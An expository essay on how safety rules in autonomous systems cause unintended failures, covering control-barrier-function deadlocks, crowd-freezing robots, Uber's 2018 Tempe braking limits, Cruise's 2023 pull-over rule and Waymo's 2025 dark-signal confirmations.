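Most repairs change either the pull towards the goal, the constraint or the controller. Reis and colleagues change the pull by rotating V as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the pull never points straight into it. Their proof requires a robot that can push itself in every direction, which excludes ordinary cars. It also requires a convex h and a V that is stronger in some directions than in others, since rotating a perfectly round V changes nothing. Tan and Dimarogonas add that the proof assumes, without showing, that the enlarged program always has a solution.

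Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, extended the approach to several obstacles by reshaping V as well as turning it. Their method requires V and every h to be quadratic, and the system must either be linear or stay still without a command and be able to move in every direction. They also discuss an older fix that breaks deadlocks by perturbing the safety constraint, and warn that it can let the robot leave the safe set if the deadlock is at the edge. According to Mestres and colleagues' result, resting deadlocks under the plain filter occur only at the edge.

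A safer way to change the constraints is to add one. *Using Circulation to Mitigate Spurious Equilibria in Control Barrier Function* (Gonçalves, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) forces the robot to circulate around an obstacle when it gets close, and reports that this worked in simulation. At the wall, this would send the robot sideways along the face until it passed a corner. *Collision Avoidance for Convex Primitives via Differentiable Optimization* (2024) adapts the method to robots with inertia, which cannot change velocity instantly. Without the added constraint, a simulated round robot with an ellipse directly between it and its goal stopped at the point where the two would touch. The drawback of circulation is that the robot may go in the wrong direction, which beside a long wall means a long detour.

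The remaining repairs change the controller. Tan and Dimarogonas give the program a controller that lowers V everywhere. Engineers can calculate this controller once they have V. It removes the resting points in open space, but a robot can still get stuck behind the disc at (0, 6). In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), Chen, Mestres and colleagues tune the controller and the filter together on simulated runs and penalise runs that end far from the goal. In their tests this removed stable resting points around obstacles, but the method requires a linear system and a linear controller. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) derives a controller that never triggers the filter, again for linear systems.

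A more ordinary solution for the wall is a route planner with a map, which would give the controller an intermediate goal beyond the corner. The same filter would then let the robot past. The deadlock occurs only when a filter is combined with a controller that heads straight for the goal. Engineers combine the two because a filter works with any controller, so one team can design for safety and another for the task. Tan and Dimarogonas trace the difficulty to this modular design, in which two requirements that make sense separately may conflict.

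Any control engineer could have foreseen the deadlock by setting the filtered velocity to zero and solving for x, which takes only a few lines for the wall. The topological argument is older than the filters, and Tan and Dimarogonas cite a 1990 paper by Daniel Koditschek and Elon Rimon for it. Gonçalves and colleagues note that robots get stuck in the same way when steered by artificial potential fields, an earlier method in which the goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. Tabuada co-wrote the 2015 paper that Tan and Dimarogonas credit for the combined program, and five years later he published the proof that the program's unwanted resting points could be stable.

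That delay is understandable, because the designers were trying to prove that a robot would not hit anything, and they did. No one can list in advance the points where a robot will get stuck among unmapped obstacles. But an engineer could have predicted from the start that the robot could stop short of its goal, and knowing that is enough to design a robot that checks whether it has stopped making progress.

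### Frozen in a crowd

Unlike walls, people move, so a robot in a crowd has to predict where they will be, and its planner rejects any path on which a collision is too likely. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, found that once the crowd is dense enough, the planner rejects every path forward and the robot stops, even though a way through usually exists. They called this the freezing robot problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, adds that the robot may make needless evasive moves, which can be more dangerous than stopping. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit the wall while trying to make way for people.

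The obvious explanation for the robot stopping is uncertainty about where people will walk. If a planner's estimate of someone's walking speed may be off by 0.3 m/s, its estimate of their position in five seconds may be off by 1.5 m. In a crowd with one person per square metre, these margins of error overlap and cover the whole floor. Many researchers therefore built better models of how individuals walk or capped the uncertainty the planner considered, both of which help in sparse crowds.

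Trautman argued that this diagnosis was wrong, because a robot can freeze even if it predicts each person's path perfectly. Suppose four people walk abreast down a corridor 3 m wide, and each takes up 0.6 m. That leaves 0.6 m, divided into five gaps of 12 cm, which are all too narrow for a robot 0.5 m wide. Even a planner that had each person's exact path for the next ten seconds would find no way through. Yet if the four moved a little closer together, as people do when someone comes the other way, the robot could pass along the wall.

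The planner's unstated assumption is that people will walk as if the robot were not there. Trautman's remedy was to predict everyone's path together, including the robot's. The method, interacting Gaussian processes, begins with a separate probability distribution over the paths each person might take, and another for the robot. It then multiplies them by an interaction term ψ:

p(all paths) ∝ ψ(all paths) × p(robot's path) × p(path 1) × … × p(path n)

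The term ψ is small for any combination of paths in which two walkers come too close, and near 1 if everyone keeps apart. In the corridor, this makes combinations in which people move closer together and the robot keeps to the side far more probable than those in which they collide. The robot takes its next move from this joint distribution, so it sets off along a path that will be clear only if the others make room.

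Trautman tested the method in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology at peak hours, using overhead cameras to track people. Over 488 runs, he compared several planners and human operators who steered the robot by remote control. A version of the joint planner that also allowed for people having several possible destinations did about as well as the human operators at densities near one person per square metre. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Another, based on a widely used method that reacts to nearby obstacles, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

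These results strongly support the remedy, because the planner without a cooperation model was both less safe and less useful. But the tests took place in one cafeteria and used overhead cameras, which give a much better view of a crowd than a robot has from the floor. By 2018 the argument that perfect prediction of individuals isn't enough had become part of the field's general account of the problem, and *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats it.

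Methods other than joint planning can also reduce freezing. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) designed a method for robots with limited-range sensors. It predicts where pedestrians are going, marks out the zone in which the robot might freeze or get in their way, and steers the robot around it. They report that it reduced the rate of freezing by more than 80% in difficult settings. A robot can only steer around such a zone if there is free floor elsewhere, so the method suits a busy hall better than a full corridor.

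The joint planner assumes that people will notice the robot and are able and willing to move. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) points out that the approach should work for people who are already walking, but that other situations call for more complex social behaviour, such as asking permission to pass between two people in conversation or waiting to one side of a narrow passage. Someone looking at a phone may not make room either. If the joint planner wrongly expects her to move, the robot will already be heading into the space she occupies, whereas the old planner's error was to keep it standing still. Designers who adopt the joint planner give up some protection against that case to get a robot that is useful in a crowd.

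Anyone who worked out how fast the uncertainty grows could have foreseen that robots would freeze. The deeper cause was harder for roboticists to see, and the effort that went into better models of individuals suggests that many of them missed it. People who studied pedestrians were better placed to see it. Trautman's interaction term draws on Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár's 1995 social forces model, which treats walkers as constantly adjusting to one another. A roboticist who had shown the planner's assumption to a pedestrian researcher, or had watched people in a corridor, would probably have learned what was wrong with it. In a cafeteria the delay did little harm, but a machine that waits for a clear path can do more harm on a public road, where it holds up the traffic behind it. This happened in San Francisco in 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic signals to request confirmation.

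## The braking limits on Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had limited how hard and how suddenly the car could brake by itself, because they did not want it to brake violently for things that weren't there. They relied on the person in the driver's seat to brake any harder.

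The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

### The rules for an emergency

The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software, and it drove itself on mapped routes at up to 45 mph. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, and passengers feel high jerk as sudden braking. Police calculated that the car could brake harder than the 7 m/s² limit on that stretch of road, at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s².

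In an emergency, the software first held back braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second, it checked that the hazard was real and looked for a way around it, and the operator could take over. The software did not alert her when the delay began. If the hazard remained after the delay, the software calculated whether braking within the two limits could avoid the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

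These rules worked badly together. An emergency was, by definition, a situation in which braking within the limits would not be enough, and a car at 45 mph travels another 20 m during the one-second delay. If someone stayed in the lane and the car could not steer round them, the permitted braking would be even less adequate after the delay. The car could therefore brake hard only if the hazard had moved or the software's first estimate had been wrong. In an emergency involving a real, stationary obstacle, the car would always give the alert and slow down gradually.

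### From detection to impact

Herzberg was crossing from the left, and the car was in the right-hand lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary, then along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
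| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary, then along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; emergency, suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane; suppression ends, alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed by about 5 mph before the impact only because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction, and it did not brake for Herzberg.

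The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary, and it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. The designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign, even to pedestrians. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movements, but only if it had classified that person consistently.

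These errors turned an ordinary stop into an emergency. From 44.6 mph, the car needed about 42 m to stop within its own limits, a distance it reached about 2.2 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. If it had predicted then that she would cross, the car could have stopped in time without breaking either limit, and action suppression would not have started. Perception and prediction were therefore the first cause of the crash on the software's side, and the braking rules mattered only in the last 1.2 seconds.

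### What harder braking would have done

When the software registered the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s. The recorded speeds put it about 22.3 m from the point of impact. Suppose it had started braking at once, with deceleration rising from zero by 5 m/s² every second. After t seconds its speed and the distance covered would have been

v = 19.3 − 2.5t²

x = 19.3t − 0.83t³

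The car would have covered the 22.3 m in about 1.24 seconds and hit the pedestrian at 15.5 m/s, or about 35 mph. The same method gives the results for other limits.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| None for the hazard (what happened) | 39 mph |
| Limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| Limits of 7 m/s² and 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 17 mph |
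| 0.92 g at once | stops about 1.6 m short |

The limit on jerk, the rate at which braking could increase, reduced the car's ability to slow down more than the limit on braking itself. At 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which was longer than it had. An engineer who looked only at the 7 m/s² cap would have greatly overestimated how much the car could slow down.

Removing action suppression alone would have changed little, because the car would still not have braked hard for a collision it could not avoid. The alert would have sounded a second earlier, which was probably still too late for the operator to do much. Uber would have had to remove both rules to slow the car even to 35 mph before impact. A collision at 35 mph has about a fifth less energy than one at 39 mph, and might well still have killed Herzberg.

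This idealised calculation assumes that the car was not already slowing when braking began. It was slowing gently, at about 1 m/s², and including this lowers the 35 mph figure to about 31 mph. The last row of the table errs in the other direction because it assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car would hit Herzberg at about 19 mph instead of stopping in time. The calculation also assumes that Herzberg stays at the point of impact, although a slowing car would have given her more time to walk clear.

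That extra time mattered in Volvo's simulation, which NTSB investigators examined. The XC90's built-in emergency braking was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo's pedestrian system was meant for speeds of up to 43 mph, slightly less than the car's speed that night. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

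Uber and Volvo had technical reasons for switching the system off. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. The engineers solved both problems within nine months of the crash. Until then, Uber's test car had weaker protection against hitting a pedestrian, in some respects, than the factory version of the same model.

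### The operator as the safeguard

Uber openly relied on the operator. Its procedures required her to watch the road, keep her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency. But the braking rules applied whether she was watching the road or her phone, although the car had a camera pointing at her. The rules rested on an unstated assumption that the operator would be attentive when the software restricted braking, without any signal that it was doing so.

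The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

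Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record the car's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change let Uber log twice as many miles with the same two drivers, and that one driver emailed the head of the unit with concerns about it. The second person had also served as a backup observer and made it harder for the first to watch television.

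The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website about human factors, criticises this ranking as inconsistent with what the NTSB itself accepted. The criticism has some merit, since the NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. But the operator went beyond letting her mind wander when she streamed a show while driving, which broke a rule she had been taught. Uber could reasonably expect most operators to obey that rule, but not all of them all the time.

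### The case for limiting false braking

A car that brakes hard whenever its software is unsure would be impractical, and sometimes dangerous because people often follow too closely. Uber had some reason to worry about this, since its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Drivers rear-end cars for other reasons too, so the count is only weak evidence that unnecessary braking caused these collisions.

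Brad Templeton, who writes about automated cars, explains the engineering well in his 4brad blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*. Early radar systems that braked for every stationary object would have stopped the car under every bridge. Templeton thinks a prototype can sensibly leave hard braking to a competent safety driver, but he sees no good reason not to alert the driver when the software detects a probable obstacle. He also suggests a better rule, which is to brake more readily when nobody is close behind the car. Uber's limits did not depend on following traffic.

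Suppose a needless emergency stop does 1 unit of harm on average, hitting a pedestrian does 1,000, and hard braking would prevent the collision. Braking is then better whenever the chance that the hazard is real exceeds about one in a thousand. Software with few false alarms should therefore brake almost every time, but for a prototype with thousands of false alarms for every real hazard, it may be right to wait a second and check, as long as someone else is watching the road. The NTSB accepted that suppression might be "reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. It objected because Uber had combined suppression with the rule against braking to soften a crash, and had removed other safeguards too.

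The case is weaker if comfort was the main motive. Templeton's post discusses a 2018 Business Insider investigation in which insiders described an order for a smoother ride before a demonstration for Uber's new chief executive. Such leaks are hard to check, and Uber told investigators that it introduced suppression because of false alarms. The two motives are compatible, since false alarms make the ride rougher for passengers.

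### Who could have foreseen it

Engineers could have found the flaw in the braking rules without any knowledge of psychology. Any engineer who followed the rules through for a person standing in the lane would have found that the car would never brake hard in an emergency. Dividing the deceleration limit of 7 m/s² by the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ shows that the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking.

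Uber also had evidence against its assumptions about people. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators regularly met jaywalkers, and its training course included them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it seldom checked the videos. Researchers had for decades studied inattention in people who monitor machines. The NTSB found that Uber should have anticipated pedestrians crossing between junctions, and that it had not adequately recognised the risk that operators would become complacent.

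Uber's executives and lawyers also received a warning from inside the company. Robbie Miller, a manager in its testing operations, emailed them on 13 March, five days before the crash. According to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018), he wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February". This rate is hard to reconcile with 37 incidents in a year and a half, unless he was also counting cars that people were driving themselves. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he complained of poor behaviour among safety drivers and proposed putting a second person back in each car. His email is good evidence that someone who ran the tests could foresee the weakness of the human safeguard. Uber had little time to rebuild its programme in five days,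 but it could have stopped driving until it had answered him.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the report. That is fair if it means that such a crash was likely sooner or later. But to predict it, someone had to consider the braking rules, the inactive Volvo system and the single operator together, and nobody at Uber had that job. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* found that Uber's self-driving unit had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan.

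### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its engineers had shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. The car now braked hard even when braking could only soften a collision, and the limit on jerk rose to 20 m/s³. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber moved its own radars to another frequency. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross between junctions. Each car again carried two people, and a new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

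Uber ran the September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that the software classified Herzberg correctly at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. At that distance the car could have stopped gently, so the result supports the changes to perception and prediction but provides little evidence about the new braking rules.

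Uber also told investigators that false alarms had not increased since it removed suppression. This is encouraging, but a car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so it has fewer emergencies to misjudge. Uber had not yet shown that it could do without the original limits at the higher speed they were meant for. Its changes also applied only to the moments before a collision, whereas Cruise's cars in San Francisco had a rule for what to do after one.

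## Cruise's rule to pull over after a collision, San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again with her trapped underneath, because its software had a rule to pull over after certain collisions. It dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

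Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. It published Exponent's findings together with a law firm's report on the aftermath, but blacked out large parts of the technical text (Cruise, 2024). Exponent also has a reputation for working with defendants, according to Smith (2024) in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) is the clearest reconstruction from these documents. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Findings that count against Cruise are therefore more reliable than those in its favor.

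### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car needs a safe way to end a trip it cannot finish, for example after a breakdown or a collision. Engineers call the state it should reach the minimal risk condition. The British Standards Institution's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of "a collision or other loss". In Cruise's scheme for malfunctions, a car with a moderate fault reached this condition by pulling over to the side of the road, but a car that had lost its main driving functions stopped quickly in its lane.

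As Koopman points out, the American standard, J3016, requires a "minimal risk condition" only to be a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which, despite its name, need not be the stop with the least risk. SAE International (2021), which publishes J3016, calls it descriptive rather than normative, so manufacturers can't use it to decide which stop is good enough. Stanford CIS (2022) distinguishes the condition that a car's driving system can attain from the one people should expect, given the car and its surroundings. Cruise's car finally came to rest with a tyre on the woman's legs. Because that stop was stable, it was arguably a minimal risk condition in the first sense, but nobody would accept it as one in the second.

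J3016 also mentions only crashes. This draws a designer's attention to the risk that, after a collision, someone will drive into the stationary car. Pulling over makes that less likely. Dragging a person already under the car is a different kind of harm, which the British phrase "other loss" covers and the American wording leaves out.

There were good reasons to clear the lane after a collision. A stationary car holds up the traffic behind it, including ambulances, and human drivers usually pull over after a minor collision. Koopman (2024) reports in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis that blocked roads or got in the way at emergencies. He suggests that such criticism may have led Cruise to make its cars pull over immediately. The published part of Exponent's report gives only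 reaching a minimal risk condition as the reason. But Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the manoeuvre as a way to minimise "safety risks and other disruption", which fits Koopman's suggestion.

### From the first impact to the last stop

The woman was crossing against the signal. She had already passed the robotaxi's lane when oncoming traffic made her stop in the next lane, in front of a Nissan.

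| Seconds from robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Woman enters the crosswalk ahead |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Robotaxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | 18.6 | Robotaxi hits her |
| 0.23 | | Its left front wheel runs over her |
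| 1.78 | 0 | First stop |
| 1.83 | up to 7.7 | Robotaxi begins to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | | Its left front wheel spins |
| 5.8 | | Software registers a malfunction and slows the car |
| 8.8 | 0 | Final stop |

The robotaxi might have avoided hitting her. It sped up while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. The software was tracking both her and the Nissan, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. Exponent calculated that a brake command at the moment she landed would have stopped the car short of her, but the command came about half a second later. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but it concedes that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

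### Two wrong inputs

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated what the car had hit, which side of the car had made contact and how serious the injury might be. It then chose a response, which in this crash depended on the location of the impact. After a frontal impact, the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a side impact, it would make an "outermost lane stop", moving to the lane nearest the edge of the road. The distinction makes some sense, because a person who walks into the door of a passing car usually ends up beside it, while a person hit by the front bumper may end up underneath.

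The software located the impact using its tracking data from the moments just before contact. By then the woman was lying so close to the car that its main laser sensors could pick up only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

The car's map also mislabelled the edge of its lane. The car was already in the outermost lane, next to a bike lane, so it had no need to move even after a side impact. But because of the map error, the software concluded that the car was not yet in an acceptable place to stop. The car would probably have stayed still if the software had either located the impact correctly or had a correct map.

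Exponent concludes that the software's failure to classify the pedestrian consistently did not contribute to the pull-over. The software did lose track of her, much as the software of Uber's car in Tempe kept discarding Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. But when Cruise's software chose a response to a collision, it treated every small or unidentified object as a pedestrian, so it was already treating this as a collision with a person when it drove on. If it had labelled her a pedestrian throughout but still placed her at the car's side, the car would have dragged her just the same. Cruise had evidently decided that its cars could move after at least some side impacts with people.

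That decision depended on the unstated assumption that the space under and around the car would be clear after a side impact. The software inferred this from the point of first contact and did not check it. The inference can be wrong even when the software identifies the point of contact correctly, because a cyclist who falls against the side of a car may land in front of its rear wheels. A camera on the left of the car showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision to the final stop. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them.

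Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The rule worked as written, but it did harm because its inputs were wrong.

A separate rule, meant for malfunctions, stopped the car. The left front wheel spun as the woman's body held the car back. The software compared the wheels' rotation, registered a fault and slowed the car to a halt over three seconds. Otherwise, according to Cruise's published report, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet looking for a place to stop. This second diagnosis, of a mechanical fault, was also wrong. It did no harm because stopping was the right response to a trapped person as well as to a broken sensor. Pulling over is right only if the diagnosis is right, so it is much riskier than stopping when the software has just lost track of someone.

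### The price of waiting

Koopman argues that a car should stay still after a collision until a remote assistant has had a brief look. Cruise already had staff who could do this at a centre in Arizona. The car connected to them within five seconds of hitting the woman, or about three seconds after its first stop, but by then it was already pulling over. One operator later recalled seeing her "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps.

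| | Car pulls over | Car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody under or against the car | Lane clears within seconds | Lane stays blocked until someone has checked |
| Somebody under the car | Car drags or crushes the person | Person stays in place until rescuers arrive |

How often the car would wait unnecessarily depends on how rare the case in the second row is. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this software once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Suppose that a robotaxi has a collision of any kind every 50,000 miles and waits two minutes after each. It would wait between 200 and 2,000 times for every such case, blocking a lane for a total of 7 to 67 hours. Even 67 hours, in two-minute pieces spread over 100 million miles, seems acceptable if it prevents someone from being dragged along a street. The waiting would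 do more harm if one of those pauses delayed an ambulance, or if the assistants took much longer than two minutes to answer.

Pulling over is most dangerous when the car has hit a pedestrian, and it is also least useful then, because the police and an ambulance will block the lane anyway. In San Francisco, firefighters had to lift the car off the woman with heavy rescue tools, and they repeatedly told the remote staff to keep it still. Cruise could have kept the pull-over for scrapes with other vehicles and made its cars wait whenever they might have hit a person, a distinction the software already made. But a traffic cone or a shopping cart blown against the door would then also keep the car stopped until someone answered.

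A remote check would not have been foolproof. Koopman notes that Cruise at first classed the crash as minor, based on its remote staff's reports, and took two hours to upgrade it. An operator who believed the crash was minor might have approved the pull-over. Koopman therefore also proposes a stricter condition that no car moves until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath, is unambiguous. A car with no sensors under its floor could seldom establish this by itself, so someone might have to go and look. In this case, the left camera's view would have been enough for an operator who checked it.

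### An "insane hypothetical"

A Cruise lawyer objected to the idea that the robotaxi should have predicted another driver's hit-and-run and braked for it. A colleague from government affairs brought up "insane hypotheticals", and the lawyer agreed, but neither was defending the pull-over. The published report includes this exchange only as an image, which the software engineer Dan Luu transcribed. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and he replies that it is "quite foreseeable" for a car to hit a pedestrian and throw her into another lane. That scenario is broader than the one the staff were discussing.

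Koopman's argument about the first collision is more convincing, since a car that can track two road users on converging paths has most of what it needs to predict that they may collide. But a safety engineer could have found the fault in the rule without foreseeing that collision, by asking what the car would do if each of the rule's inputs was wrong. If the impact location was wrong, the car might drive off with somebody underneath it. People can end up under a car in many ways, and most drivers would know to look before moving.

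No public document shows that anyone at Cruise raised this before the crash. That is only weak evidence that nobody did, because Cruise blacked out Exponent's account of the reasons for the pull-over criteria.

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". Cruise later estimated that such a crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That was little reassurance for a company with plans to grow, since a fleet of 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years.

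The top of Cruise's range, one such collision every 100 million miles, also looks optimistic. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the crash. The chance of such a collision by then would have been about 5% at that rate, and about 39% at one every 10 million miles. A single crash isn't enough to establish the rate, but it fits the lower end of the range better.

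### The recall

The day after the crash, Cruise showed regulators a video of it, or tried to. A poor internet connection may have kept them from seeing the dragging in the video, and Cruise did not mention the dragging in most of those meetings. On 24 October California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, citing both the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it.

On 2 November Cruise recalled the collision detection software on 950 vehicles. Cruise described the defect as a tendency to pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response", which could happen after the car hit a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise wrote that with the updated software the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. It had already installed the update on test cars with human supervisors and promised to install it on the rest before they drove unsupervised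 again.

It is unclear from the wording what Cruise changed. The recalled software both diagnosed the collision and chose the response, so the update may have improved the diagnosis, or it may have made the car stay put whenever it might have hit a person. Only the second change would protect someone if the software misdiagnosed another collision. Cruise reported one result, for the crash that prompted the update, and either change could have produced it.

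The update was never tested in a driverless service. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise had ceased operations and that none of its automated driving systems remained on public roads. Waymo, the other large robotaxi company in San Francisco, had cars that stopped and sent requests for human help in uncertain situations, and in 2025 many of them sent requests at the same time.

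## Waymo's request for confirmation at dark traffic signals, San Francisco, 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark in much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis had a rule for dark signals, which worked for about five hours. Then cars began stopping at junctions to wait for a remote worker to confirm that they could go, and some got in the way of emergency services.

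### Asking before crossing

A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. Sometimes the car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it should go, and it stays stopped until someone answers. Axios explains that the assistants, who do not steer the car, respond to specific requests when the driving software needs help.

Asking for confirmation makes sense because a dead signal can look much like a working one that the cameras can't read, for instance against a low sun. A car that confused the two might stop briefly at a red light and then drive into the cross traffic. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, describes a trade-off in which asking too often uses up staff and delays trips, but a car that asks too seldom may do something dangerous.

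Three days after the blackout, Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had set up the checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had been effective in smaller outages. At a single broken signal, the check delays a passenger only briefly. A similar check after a collision might well have kept Cruise's car from dragging a woman along the street in 2023.

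Waymo assumed, without quite saying so, that an assistant would soon be free. Waymo (2026) came close to stating this in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its taxi service. The company wrote that the cars wait until an assistant deals with their request, "which usually happens promptly". It described no time limit after which a car would decide for itself or move out of the way.

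### Two sets of figures

According to the filing, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars crossed them without notable trouble. Around 3 PM, Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 PM, requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and resumed it the next day in most of the city. By its count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

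The city's figures come from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), which summarised a public hearing held on 2 March 2026.

| | Waymo | City |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 829 operated in the blackout area | over 1,500 stalled |
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 | |
| Manual retrievals | under 4% of those stops | at least 63 |
| Cars that first responders moved | 2 | at least 2 |
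| Emergency services | a "small number" of obstructions | ambulance delayed 40 minutes, firefighters blocked at two fires |

The city's figure of 1,500 cars can't be right if only 829 were in the area. It is almost certainly a misreading of Waymo's 1,593 stops, about two per car. The two counts of retrievals agree, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

Waymo's total overstates the effect of the rule because it includes stops with other causes, such as congestion and erratic human drivers. But even if each stop lasted only the minimum of two minutes, the stops add up to 53 hours. One of the two fires that firefighters had trouble reaching was the substation fire itself.

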